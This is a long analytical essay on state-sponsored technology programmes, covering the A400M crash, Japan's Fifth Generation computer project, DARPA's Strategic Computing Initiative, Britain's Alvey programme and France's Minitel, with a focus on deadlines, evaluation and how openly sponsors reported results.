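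Airbus was under schedule pressure. The programme was years late, and Airbus had delivered only 12 of the 174 aircraft on order, with about 20 more on the assembly line. It had replaced the head of its military aircraft business in January 2015 after further delays, and the Turkish aircraft was due for delivery in June. Such pressure could plausibly make workers less careful with software. But Hepher's account of the investigators' findings does not list the schedule as a cause, and no published evidence shows a government demanding that Airbus skip a check.

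The customers reacted more cautiously than the company. After the crash, Britain, Germany and Turkey suspended flights, and Spain withdrew Airbus's permit to test new A400Ms there. Three days after the crash, Airbus flew another A400M from France with its head of military aircraft on board, to demonstrate confidence. It did not tell operators to check their engine control units until a week later. In June, after finding no similar fault in the delivered aircraft, Airbus told AIN that it saw no reason for operators not to fly (*Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash*, 2015). Britain's Royal Air Force still wanted more data before resuming flights.

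The public learned much less about the Seville crash, where the governments were customers as well as sponsors, than about the Concorde crash of 2000. A civilian team began the investigation but withdrew because it did not know the military systems well enough, and a military agency took over. A Spanish judge kept the flight recorder data secret, as DW reported, and Airbus's chief executive complained that this was delaying the search for the cause. The military agency then kept its final report confidential.

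### What accident rates can show

The main public accident statistics come from Boeing and Airbus, which both have an interest in how airlines and passengers see their products. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers 1959 to 2025, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers 1958 to 2025. Airbus groups aircraft by technological generation, so its own models are grouped with Boeing's, while Boeing's tables compare individual models. Neither company's figures are a fair ranking of manufacturers.

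The most useful comparison is between two similar aircraft that compete directly, the Airbus A320 family and the Boeing 737 Next Generation. In figures Boeing published in the mid-2010s, each had about one hull loss for every four million departures. Hull losses include aircraft damaged beyond economic repair, even when nobody died. The similar rates give no sign that state-backed Airbus built a more dangerous aircraft, or a safer one.

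When a model has made fewer flights, one crash can change its recorded accident rate a lot. The Boeing 787 had no fatal hull loss until an Air India crash in 2025, according to Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, which uses Boeing's figures. Suppose a model has made five million flights without a fatal crash. Its recorded rate is zero, but a model with a true rate of 0.6 fatal crashes per million flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same record. One crash would raise the recorded rate to 0.2 per million.

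Even a large difference in accident rates between Airbus and Boeing would not isolate the effect of state support. Older models have more accidents, and airlines that train pilots poorly or fly to poor airports may favour one manufacturer. Boeing has also had state support. The World Trade Organization found that both companies received unlawful subsidies, Airbus through launch aid and Boeing through American research programmes and tax breaks.

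Private competition can also create dangerous deadlines. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX after Airbus began selling a more efficient A320. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that pressure to compete with the new A320 had compromised safety.

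## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project promise, and how open was it about results?

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1993. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded it, hoping for computers that could draw logical conclusions, translate languages and hold conversations. A computer project can fall short of most of its promises without hurting anyone, so its sponsor is freer to decide what to admit than it would be after an air crash, which somebody has to explain. Because the Fifth Generation project endangered nobody, it is evidence about ambition, deadlines and candour, but not about how a sponsor handles hazards.

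The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and a co-author noted in their evaluation that the project's applications were only demonstrations. One program suggested how criminal law might apply to a new case, and its mistakes could have harmed defendants if courts had used it.

### The plan of 1981

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, to study a computer that would break with past designs. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays the official history. The industry had named earlier generations of computers after their components, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits, but the fifth would differ in what it could do. A committee of professors, government researchers, users and computer makers began work in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings.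 The competitors Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba all had people on it. Betting on bicycle races, which helped to fund Japanese industrial research, partly funded the study.

MITI announced the project at an international conference in October 1981. By then the committee had set out its ideas in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). It expected the new computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, raising productivity in farming, fishing and offices, saving energy, and helping Japan to care for an ageing population. It also set numerical targets:

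- **Translation:** a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, with people correcting the rest, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translation.
- **Speech:** a typewriter that took dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and corrected the speaker's errors.
- **Questions:** a system that answered questions in several professional fields, using at least 10,000 rules.
- **Speed:** a maximum of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second.

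The committee wanted computers that could detect and repair their own faults, because failures would do more damage as computers spread. It also warned against letting rulers use computers to govern people, or letting computers "turn against mankind".

### What a logical inference is

A conventional program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down what is true and leaves the computer to work out what follows. Here is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

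```
parent(aiko, ken).
parent(ken, mari).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Mari's parent. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If someone asks whether Aiko is Mari's grandparent, the computer looks for a Y that satisfies both conditions, finds Ken, and answers yes, without the programmer having to specify how to search.

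Each application of a rule like this is roughly one logical inference. JIPDEC estimated that an inference took an ordinary computer 100 to 1,000 instructions, and that the computers of 1981 could make 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. The new machines therefore had to be at least 1,000 times faster. The planners hoped to reach that speed by using many processors at once, so that each could check different candidates for Y among thousands of facts.

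### An institute staffed by competitors

In 1982 the government and the manufacturers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The manufacturers owned it and lent it their engineers, but MITI paid for its research. Michard (1992) reports that ICOT grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the staff at around 100 young engineers and the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

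The plan had three stages: three years on basic technology, four on parts of the system and three on a complete prototype. MITI spent about ¥8 billion on the first stage, ¥22 billion on the second and ¥21 billion on the third. It then added an eleventh year, at about ¥3.6 billion, to evaluate and improve the prototype.

This arrangement let the manufacturers learn while each risked only some engineers' time, and none had to promise to buy or sell the result. MITI let the computer makers remain doubtful, whereas Concorde's sponsors had paid BOAC, the state airline, to look like a willing customer.

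The exchange of staff may have been the project's most lasting benefit. Evan Tick, an American who worked at ICOT for a year, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that ICOT's engineers talked to people from other companies, universities and abroad far more than Japanese corporate researchers normally did. He adds that several later changed employers, which surprised some of the companies that had lent them.

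### What ICOT built

ICOT's engineers began with the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation that ran an extended form of Prolog. They wrote its whole operating system in the same language. But Prolog is awkward for parallel work because it tries one possibility after another and goes back when it reaches a dead end, by which time other processors may have started using the results.

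The researchers therefore changed languages. Building on British and Israeli work, Kazunori Ueda designed GHC, in which a process that could apply several rules commits to one and drops the others. Because the process never has to reverse that choice, processors can safely pass results to one another. Unlike Prolog, however, GHC does not automatically search through the alternatives. It became the core of KL1, the language for all the later machines. Koichi Furukawa, who had helped to plan the project and later summarised its research, considered GHC its most important achievement.

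The Parallel Inference Machines (PIM) came in five models. The project's official final evaluation, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト最終評価報告書* (1993), gives their measured speeds. The largest model, PIM/p, had 512 processors and a peak speed of 156 million inferences a second. PIM/m reached 153 million with 256 processors. Both were about 100 times as fast as a large general-purpose computer, and the evaluation calls them the fastest inference machines in the world. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, the National Science Museum in Tokyo now keeps examples of both.

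Peak speed is a poor guide to useful work, because processors often wait for one another. A program that proved mathematical theorems ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. A chip simulator ran 166 times as fast, and a program that planned chip wiring ran 92 times as fast. The legal program's search for similar past cases took over two hours on one processor and about three minutes on 64. These are impressive results for problems that were hard to divide up. The theorem prover also settled part of an open problem in algebra.

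The evaluation also includes less flattering figures. On one hard set of equations, ICOT's solver took 443 minutes on a single processor, while a rival program took 90. ICOT's solver was faster only with more processors, finishing in 79 minutes with 12.

### Why the machines did not sell

Ordinary commercial computers were improving quickly. If PIM was 100 times as fast as a mainframe in 1993, the mainframe could make about 1.5 million inferences a second. Compared with JIPDEC's figures for 1981, ordinary computers had become 15 to 150 times faster at inference, the Fifth Generation's speciality, without being redesigned for logic. The comparison is rough, since the tests may have differed, but it shows how much a specialised machine had to improve just to stay ahead.

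The theorem prover's results show more clearly how much the special hardware helped. On 256 processors, it was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as a leading American prover on a workstation, but most of that lead came from the number of processors. On a single PIM processor it was only two to five times as fast, and part of that advantage probably came from a better proof method. A buyer could expect ordinary workstations to close such a gap within a few years.

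Tick acknowledged that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog the new RISC microprocessors, chips that used simple instructions and performed better every year. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel likewise concedes that general-purpose machines can improve so much while engineers are building a specialised one that they cancel out its advantage. He still expected dedicated logic machines to win in the end.

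The choice of programming language made the problem worse. Feigenbaum and his co-author thought the manufacturers became disenchanted because ICOT had produced no stream of applications that customers found effective, and because it worked only in a language outside the mainstream. A company that bought a machine that used this language would have had to retrain its programmers and rewrite its software. The planners had foreseen this in 1981, when they wanted the new systems to be flexible enough to run existing programs.

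The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven defends the choice of logic in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992). He argues that there was no real alternative when the project began, because neural networks, programs that learn from examples, were "a good seven years away". This is a fair defence of the decision in 1982, but a weaker one of keeping to one approach for a decade.

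### Were the goals rewritten?

The official 1993 evaluation matches the 1981 targets closely on speed but poorly on almost everything an ordinary user would have noticed.

| | Plan of 1981 | Official evaluation of 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences a second | 100 million to 1 billion | Over 150 million |
| Translation | 100,000 words, 90 per cent accurate | No translation system among the main applications |
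| Speech and images | Dictation with 10,000 words; a store of about 100,000 images | No concrete interface built |
| Knowledge base | 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, searched in seconds | Goal judged met, without a figure for capacity |
| Prototype | Ready in 1990 | Finished in the extended final stage |

Even the success on speed depends on which target is used. The evaluation committee wrote that PIM had far exceeded the original goal of 100 million inferences a second. But 100 million was the bottom of the range JIPDEC had set for maximum performance, and PIM's 156 million is less than a sixth of the top. Furukawa described the hardware goal as a prototype with a thousand processors. ICOT built 1,056, but divided them among five separate machines.

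Defenders of the project reply that critics are judging it by the wrong goals. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They say that MITI wanted to fund basic research that would benefit researchers everywhere, and that it succeeded. They were not neutral, since they had first published the study in 1995 through MITI's own research institute.

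Basic research was a declared aim of the project from the start, rather than an excuse invented later for poor sales. In 1981, JIPDEC's committee wrote that Japan should stop catching up with other countries and contribute original technology. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, told Creative Computing (1984) that anyone seeking short-term benefits did not need a national project, because companies could manage those alone.

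But "never the goal" goes too far. The same committee said the new computers were meant partly to meet international competition. It expected the project to foster creative technology in Japan's computer industry and to give the country "bargaining power". The following March, JIPDEC's research and development plan, *第5世代のコンピュータ研究開発計画* (1982), still described computers for practical use in the 1990s. MITI wanted both scientific prestige and a stronger industry, and its officials naturally emphasised the prestige once the industry had lost interest.

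Bibel's subtler defence was that the planners had included a vision of intelligent machines for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the project's final targets. He may be right about the grander passages on farming and old age. He is less convincing about translation and speech, because JIPDEC printed the required vocabularies and accuracy in a table of targets. Even if those numbers were only there to win political support, it was reasonable for the public to believe them.

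Dropping a target can be justified. The planners had said in 1981 that they would keep re-evaluating the work as technology changed, and ICOT's researchers had good reasons to narrow it. They found that a computer needed an enormous amount of background knowledge to make sense of speech or images, so from the middle of the project they concentrated on written language and ways of representing knowledge. They also added work on genetics and law, which the original plan had not included. The official evaluation explains these changes and admits that full practical systems still faced many unsolved problems, but it concludes that the project had opened a new generation of computers. An attentive reader could find the shortfalls but had to reconcile them with that conclusion.

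### How much outsiders could see

ICOT was unusually open for a national technology project of the 1980s. MITI invited foreign institutes to take part from the beginning, and Bibel gave one of six invited lectures at the 1981 conference. Individual researchers visited first, regular workshops with other countries followed in the middle stage, and by the end foreign groups were sharing ICOT's tools in joint research. According to the official evaluation, ICOT published its results without distinguishing between Japanese and foreign readers. Gilles Kahn of INRIA, the French national computing institute, remarked that before the project Europeans had seen Japan's technology but not the faces of its researchers.

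Some visitors saw much more than conference talks. Tick visited in February 1987 and returned that September for a year, as the first researcher funded by the US National Science Foundation's ICOT programme. He worked on the performance of parallel logic languages, where flattering claims would have been easy to check. None of the aircraft programmes described earlier gave a foreign specialist comparable day-to-day access, though an unfinished airliner involves more commercial and military secrets.

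At ICOT's international conference in June 1992, the Japanese government announced that it would release all the project's results at home and abroad, according to *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a Korean assessment of the project (황, 1992). MITI made the software free to everyone. This was generous, but at first few people could make much use of the software because it needed a PSI or PIM computer, and hardly anyone outside the project had one. ICOT had also released a version of the KL1 language for Unix, the standard operating system in research laboratories, but it was only good enough for learning the language and could not run the large programs.

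MITI then paid for a two-year follow-on project, starting in April 1993, to move the software onto ordinary machines. The developers planned a version for Unix workstations that September, ten times as fast as the old one, and another for parallel Unix computers in 1994. By then the people who might have tested ICOT's claims in 1988 or 1990 had moved on to other things. The *FGCS Digital Archive* still offers the papers and programs, but some of the software will not run on current computers, which makes ICOT's work harder to repeat.

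### Evaluation by friends

In June 1992 ICOT held a workshop at which foreign researchers evaluated the project. The organisers invited people who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, so the evaluators were well informed but hardly neutral. Bibel admitted that readers might think him biased, and asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science. Ehud Shapiro had designed one of the languages that influenced GHC.

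Shapiro (1992), the frankest description of the occasion, compares it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with a "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and ask for more money. Shapiro joined in and advised ICOT to offer research grants of about ¥10 million a year to perhaps 50 groups around the world, which would have made foreign specialists in logic programming the main beneficiaries.

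These same friends nevertheless made serious criticisms, and the workshop's proceedings include them:

- Most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the heavy investment in it a mistake.
- Shapiro had hoped that logic programming would prove its superiority beyond doubt and that commercial applications would be well under way. Neither had happened.
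- He blamed this partly on testing the applications inside ICOT, when the people who needed them should have developed them.
- Bibel thought the economic impact so far was probably close to zero, though he considered it too early to judge basic research that way.

Such criticism is good evidence that ICOT did not demand silence from the people it hosted. The weakness was in who judged the project and by what standards. Bibel rejected checking the results item by item against the 1981 report, which he called the accountant's way of judging. He believed ICOT had reached all its core targets and dropped only less central ones. A sceptical computer manufacturer, or a translator waiting for the promised machine, might have disagreed about which targets were core.

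MITI also had less to lose from openness than most sponsors would. Japan wanted to answer the complaint that it exploited foreign ideas and contributed none, so publishing the research helped MITI's reputation even when the results were disappointing. ICOT had no accident to explain, no passengers to reassure and, as it turned out, no product to protect from competitors. Its candour shows that state sponsorship and disclosure can go together, but not whether MITI would have been as frank about a fault that injured someone.

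### What the ten-year term did

MITI had planned for a decade of work, so ICOT could rebuild a programming language from the ground up, which would be hard for a firm that had promised investors a product the next year. The money was not guaranteed, since MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance, but spending rose from an average of about ¥2.7 billion a year in the first stage to about ¥7 billion in the third. Bibel thought one of the project's great virtues was that Japan had chosen long-range goals and kept them for so long.

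The three stages also gave MITI something like the break points that Concorde lacked. According to the project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT was to plan each stage in detail at the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on what it had achieved. MITI never stopped the work at the end of a stage, and it is unclear how poor the results would have had to be for it to do so. But it could end the project without breaking a treaty or closing a factory. The project ran a year over and the follow-on lasted two more, but both cost little compared with the original budget. The software's supporters warned that it would die without ICOT, an argument Concorde's defenders would have recognised, but MITI gave them much less than they asked for.

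The fixed term may also have encouraged ICOT to finish its existing plan. Its researchers changed a great deal within logic programming, replacing Prolog with KL1 and abandoning speech, but they kept logic and special hardware, the two commitments that hurt the commercial case. The applications needed the finished machines and basic software, so they came near the end, which Shapiro thought left too little time to develop them. By the time anyone could see whether customers wanted the system, no money was left to design a different one.

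Tick also felt the pressure of the timetable. He proposed a permanent institute of computer science that would bring companies, universities and foreign visitors together "without the pressure of producing advanced technology products in limited time periods". This would have removed the deadline, but also the clear end point that made it easy for MITI to stop the project.

Japan changed its approach through a new programme, Real World Computing. A committee was already meeting to set it up in May 1992, while ICOT was still at work. Treleaven read the planning documents and found them almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan, with neural networks in place of logic. The timing suggests that the ministry found it easier to start again than to redirect a project halfway through. No surviving account describes MITI or ICOT rejecting a proposal to abandon logic, so it remains an inference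 that the ten-year term helped keep the project on that course. Many of the researchers believed in logic and might have kept to it under any timetable.

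## How did fear of Japan shape rival computing programmes?

When MITI announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981, the United States led Japan in almost every branch of computing, but the news still alarmed many Americans. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) link this alarm to Japan's success in other industries. Japanese firms had challenged American makers of cars and consumer electronics, and had overtaken American memory-chip makers within a decade. Many people expected the same to happen in AI.

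### The alarm

Edward Feigenbaum, who later helped to evaluate the Japanese project, visited Japan and wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention, and that the United States did not see the danger. Feigenbaum repeated this argument to a House committee and suggested that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his own work, should be part of the response.

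Other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Congress took his warnings about Japan seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista recommended giving him substantially more.

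### Four responses

| Programme | Dates | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, an American industry consortium | Opened September 1983 | About $300 million over eight years, from member companies | Shared research on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design |
| Alvey, Britain | June 1983 to June 1988 | £350 million, of which the government offered £200 million | A more competitive British industry, through joint research on microelectronics, software and AI |
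| ESPRIT, European Community | First phase 1984 to 1988 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency), half of it public | Stronger European firms, through joint research across borders |
| Strategic Computing, US Defense Department | 1983 to 1993 | $600 million planned for the first five years, about $1 billion in the end | Machine intelligence for military use |

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) had no state sponsor. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought 18 industry leaders together in Florida early in 1982. Companies paid a fee to join, at first $150,000 and later $1 million, and then chose which research to fund. Those that funded a line of research had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Many members did not want government money because of the rules that came with it, but Congress helped by reducing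 members' liability under the antitrust laws.

In Britain, too, the request came from industry. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in April 1983 that firms had asked for a committee on joint research because of "the increasing threat of overseas competition". John Alvey of British Telecom chaired the committee. In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asks why a government that advocated withdrawing from the market then funded a joint research programme.

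Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey until 1987, later concluded that research money alone could not build an industry. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he said the programme improved collaboration between companies and universities and trained many skilled people, but led to few commercially successful products. Oakley was an insider, but he had little reason to understate what he had achieved.

Outsiders also examined Alvey. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) assessed the programme's value for money three months before it was due to end. The official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), came three years after the planned end, too late to change the programme. ESPRIT lasted longer, and the European Commission's *ESPRIT* report for 1991–92 still described new results.

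### A research plan with weapons at the top

The Strategic Computing Initiative began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn thought that microelectronics, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He pictured them as layers of a pyramid. Better chips would make better computers possible, and those computers would run better AI. Useful applications would follow, but nobody could predict which ones or when.

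Cooper did not think he could sell that to Congress. He wanted named products, delivery dates and measurable milestones, which would "pull" the research along. *Computing, research, and war* notes that the American military had paid for most AI research since the late 1950s, but had not tied it to specific products until the 1980s. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had another official rewrite the plan around three products, one for each service:

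- **Army:** an Autonomous Land Vehicle that could drive itself across country.
- **Air Force:** a Pilot's Associate, a set of programs to advise a pilot on threats, tactics and the state of the aircraft.
- **Navy:** a battle management system to help commanders assess threats and plan operations.

DARPA's final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), appeared on 28 October, and President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December. As an example of what the land vehicle might do, the plan described a 50 km cross-country reconnaissance trip at up to 60 km/h. The onboard computers would need to carry out at least 10 billion instructions a second to interpret the camera images, while conventional computers of the time managed 30 to 40 million.

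### The vehicle on the road

Clinton Kelly, who managed the land vehicle for DARPA, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, so he settled for a schedule he considered too easy, though the researchers considered it too hard. The schedule called for the vehicle to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, according to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*.

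In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. Soon afterwards DARPA added a public trial for May 1985, six months before the first one originally planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that it may have chosen the new date to coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

The first version worked in three steps. One program found the edges of the road in the camera image and calculated its centre line. A second checked this against earlier images and chose a path, and a third steered along it. If the vision program failed, the vehicle could continue without it for up to a quarter of the distance. According to Lockheed Martin, which Martin Marietta later became part of, 80 military and academic officials came to watch.

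| Public trial | What DARPA wanted | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of fairly straight paved road, at least 75 per cent of it by vision | 1,016 m at an average of about 3.5 km/h, with 870 m by vision |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a straight, 3 km/h round a sharp bend, then turn and come back, all by vision | Passed |
| June 1986 | In the original plan, up to 20 km/h and steering round fixed objects | Followed the road well, but engineers added obstacle avoidance only afterwards |
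| November 1987 | A top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

In the summer of 1987 the vehicle also crossed open country on a route it had planned from a digital map, avoiding gullies and bushes. Roland and Shiman call this a first for an autonomous vehicle.

### "Too much demo-driven"

These were real achievements, but the researchers who were supposed to benefit complained about how Martin Marietta reached them. Getting the vehicle to see a road was harder than anyone had expected, because shadows, patches of new asphalt and low autumn sun all interfered with its vision. With a trial due every few months, the engineers chose methods that would work on their own test track. One method assumed the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate. A program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised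 that its developers could not test it in a car park.

University researchers were also meant to use the vehicle as a laboratory, but it was usually busy, and the engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 trial. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful trial, DARPA officials and researchers met to review the work. Thorpe's colleague Takeo Kanade called the programme "too much demo-driven" and said Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques.

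DARPA's contracting made it almost unavoidable that trials of the Autonomous Land Vehicle would have little new research to draw on. Martin Marietta started work in August 1984, but most of the university teams that were to supply the vehicle's vision software did not have contracts until 1985, and some waited until 1986.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had foreseen the problem and backed a second, cheaper vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. It moved at 10 cm a second in early tests, and its experiments could fail without the press or Congress noticing. Thorpe's team at Carnegie Mellon kept improving the design, and a successor built in the 1990s reached about 100 km/h on a highway. Faster computers must account for some of the increase, but the team had also been free to try ideas that might not work.

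DARPA dropped the milestones after the November review and cancelled the project in April 1988. The army had never shown much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

The navy's planning system at Pearl Harbor did much better. Its developers installed a trial version near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but kept it isolated so that a fault could not affect real operations. Navy officers tried it and reported what was wrong. They wanted a tool that worked, so they had a reason to look for failures. The land vehicle's main audience, by contrast, was Congress and the press, and Martin Marietta had a strong reason to avoid failing in front of them.

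### Could anyone trust the software?

Many computer scientists objected that armed forces would come to rely on programs nobody could make dependable. That was a safety hazard, whereas a wrong turn on a test track near Denver was a risk to the programme. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of an electronic discussion at a Xerox research centre, led the criticism. Its members worried about machines that could decide to kill, and about the quality of those decisions. Severo Ornstein, one of its leading figures, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype".

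Much of the argument over Strategic Computing was about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against nuclear missiles that Reagan had announced in March 1983. Many people thought Strategic Computing was a way of paying for SDI. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this, but the suspicion was understandable, because DARPA's 1983 plan named missile defence as a job that needed automated systems.

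The software engineer David Parnas (1985) made the technical case against SDI, arguing that no known method could make its software trustworthy and that AI research would not help. The AI pioneer John McCarthy disagreed, and a draft of his reply, *Computing for SDI*, maintains that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. McCarthy was right in principle, but Parnas was asking whether anyone could verify this particular system, which nobody could test in a real nuclear war.

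*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* is more directly relevant to Strategic Computing. It warns that overestimating expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, could be "exceedingly dangerous" in nuclear weapons systems. The title alludes to a night in 1960 when an American early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a missile attack because no specialist had thought to give the system a rule about the moon.

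The Pentagon answered that people would stay involved. Schwartz reported that officials told Congress "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. That fits the Pilot's Associate and the navy's systems, which gave advice. It is less convincing for missile defence, where there might be no time for anyone to consider the advice. When Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked Cooper whether a president could realistically make the decision to fire, he dismissed the question as hypothetical.

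Cooper privately doubted that SDI could work at all, but he defended it to the senators because it was the president's policy. He had the technical knowledge to warn Congress, but he reassured it instead. This is the clearest case in this programme of sponsorship keeping bad news from the people who needed it.

In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the military uses of the Strategic Computing programme in a report that also included two dissents. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had worked on the American air defence network, doubted that AI was ready. Brooks also feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". But their comments were deep inside the report, and the programme had already started.

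Strategic Computing's technology fell short of the autonomous weapons that CPSR feared, so nobody tested the safeguards or found out how safe the weapons would have been.

### Did the sponsors believe in the threat?

Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see the Fifth Generation project and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. The project's later results showed that they were largely right. But they did not correct Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan partly to collect material for the argument.

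In a September 1982 draft of the plan, Kahn justified the programme by competition with Japan, which he said intended to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. By May 1983 he was naming the Soviet Union as the main reason in his draft, while the research stayed much the same.

Congress could have checked the threat against Japan's own targets and spending. The targets, published in 1981, were ambitious enough to invite doubt. The spending was modest. MITI's ¥8 billion for the first three years, about $33 million at the exchange rates of the time, was less than Strategic Computing received in its first year. The whole Japanese project ended up costing less than half as much as the American response, though Congress could not have known that in 1983.

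Fear of Japan was more justified in chips, where Japanese companies really were taking the market. The mistake was to assume that their success in manufacturing memory would carry over to AI, which depended on solving open research problems. British ministers in the 1960s had similarly hurried to beat an American supersonic airliner that never flew.

The American lead in AI and software grew during the 1980s, but there is little sign that anyone revised the programmes because of it. Hansard shows that in November 1987, seven months before Alvey was due to end, Britain was still considering what should follow it. DARPA changed course for other reasons. A law to reduce the federal deficit cut its budget, and Reagan's decision to protect SDI made the cuts to Strategic Computing worse. Then, as machine intelligence proved unattainable, managers turned to building faster computers for scientific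 problems.

DARPA gradually stopped using the programme's name while funding continued under the same budget heading. It did not announce that the original goal had failed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, noticed the switch in 1993, but Congress never asked for a full account.

DARPA also commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and then withdrew its support. According to Roland, the head of the computing office reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians did not think DARPA was hiding anything in particular, though they never got all the files they had been promised. They finished the book without DARPA's money and were free to publish their findings.

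## What happened when national suppliers built systems a country depended on?

A whole country may depend on a telephone network or government computer system soon after it opens, whereas few people ever had to rely on the Fifth Generation machines or their rivals. The same software runs in every exchange or branch, so one mistake can appear everywhere at once. The people affected usually have no other supplier. An airline could refuse to buy Concorde, but a French household in 1985 couldn't choose another telephone company, and a British village postmaster couldn't choose another accounting system.

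Telecom equipment has to meet technical standards. But unlike airliners, France's Minitel service, Huawei's equipment in Britain and the British Post Office's Horizon system did not need an independent authority to approve each of them as a whole before people depended on them.

### France gives away its terminals

In 1974 only 12 per cent of French homes had a telephone, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). The state telecommunications administration, the DGT, won approval for a plan to add 14 million lines in seven years, and then looked for new services to run on them. It chose the Minitel, a small screen and keyboard connected to the telephone line. Subscribers could use it to search the directory, book train tickets, read the news or exchange messages.

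Companies would not create services without users, who had no reason to want a terminal until services existed. The DGT solved this problem by offering an electronic directory and lending out terminals free. An official account from January 1986, reproduced by the telecommunications history site Histel France (2025), argues that only the DGT could have afforded this.

The original, more ambitious plan was to install 30 million terminals by 1992. The President's council considered it in July 1980 but postponed the decision because newspapers objected and the economics needed more study, according to Resendem's *Quelques jalons concernant la naissance et le développement de la télématique*, a chronology of the project. François-Régis Hutin of the newspaper Ouest-France complained that officials seemed to want to make the system irreversible before anyone could debate it. After the 1981 election,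 the new government made the electronic directory voluntary.

Engineers had some freedom over dates. In June 1980 the head of the DGT, Gérard Théry, asked the team running a trial at Vélizy, near Paris, for a precise opening date, but did not get one. A month later the team proposed June 1981, and the trial officially opened in July 1981.

The number of terminals still grew very fast once the national service began. Resendem counts 11,000 at the end of 1982, 110,000 a year later, 530,000 at the end of 1984 and more than 1.2 million at the end of 1985.

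### Why the network collapsed

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, a Minitel user dialled a gateway and typed the code of a service. The gateway then opened a "virtual circuit", a temporary path across the Transpac data network to the service's computer.

The Transpac network opened in December 1978 to serve businesses. The state owned 77 per cent of the company that ran it, according to Schafer (2005) in *Évolution du nombre d'accès directs commerciaux à Transpac*. At the end of 1984, public administrations, banks and finance companies had 41 per cent of the network's lines. Some telecommunications officials had wanted a separate network for the Minitel, because they did not want to entrust its traffic to an outside company. They used Transpac because only its equipment could record all the details needed for billing.

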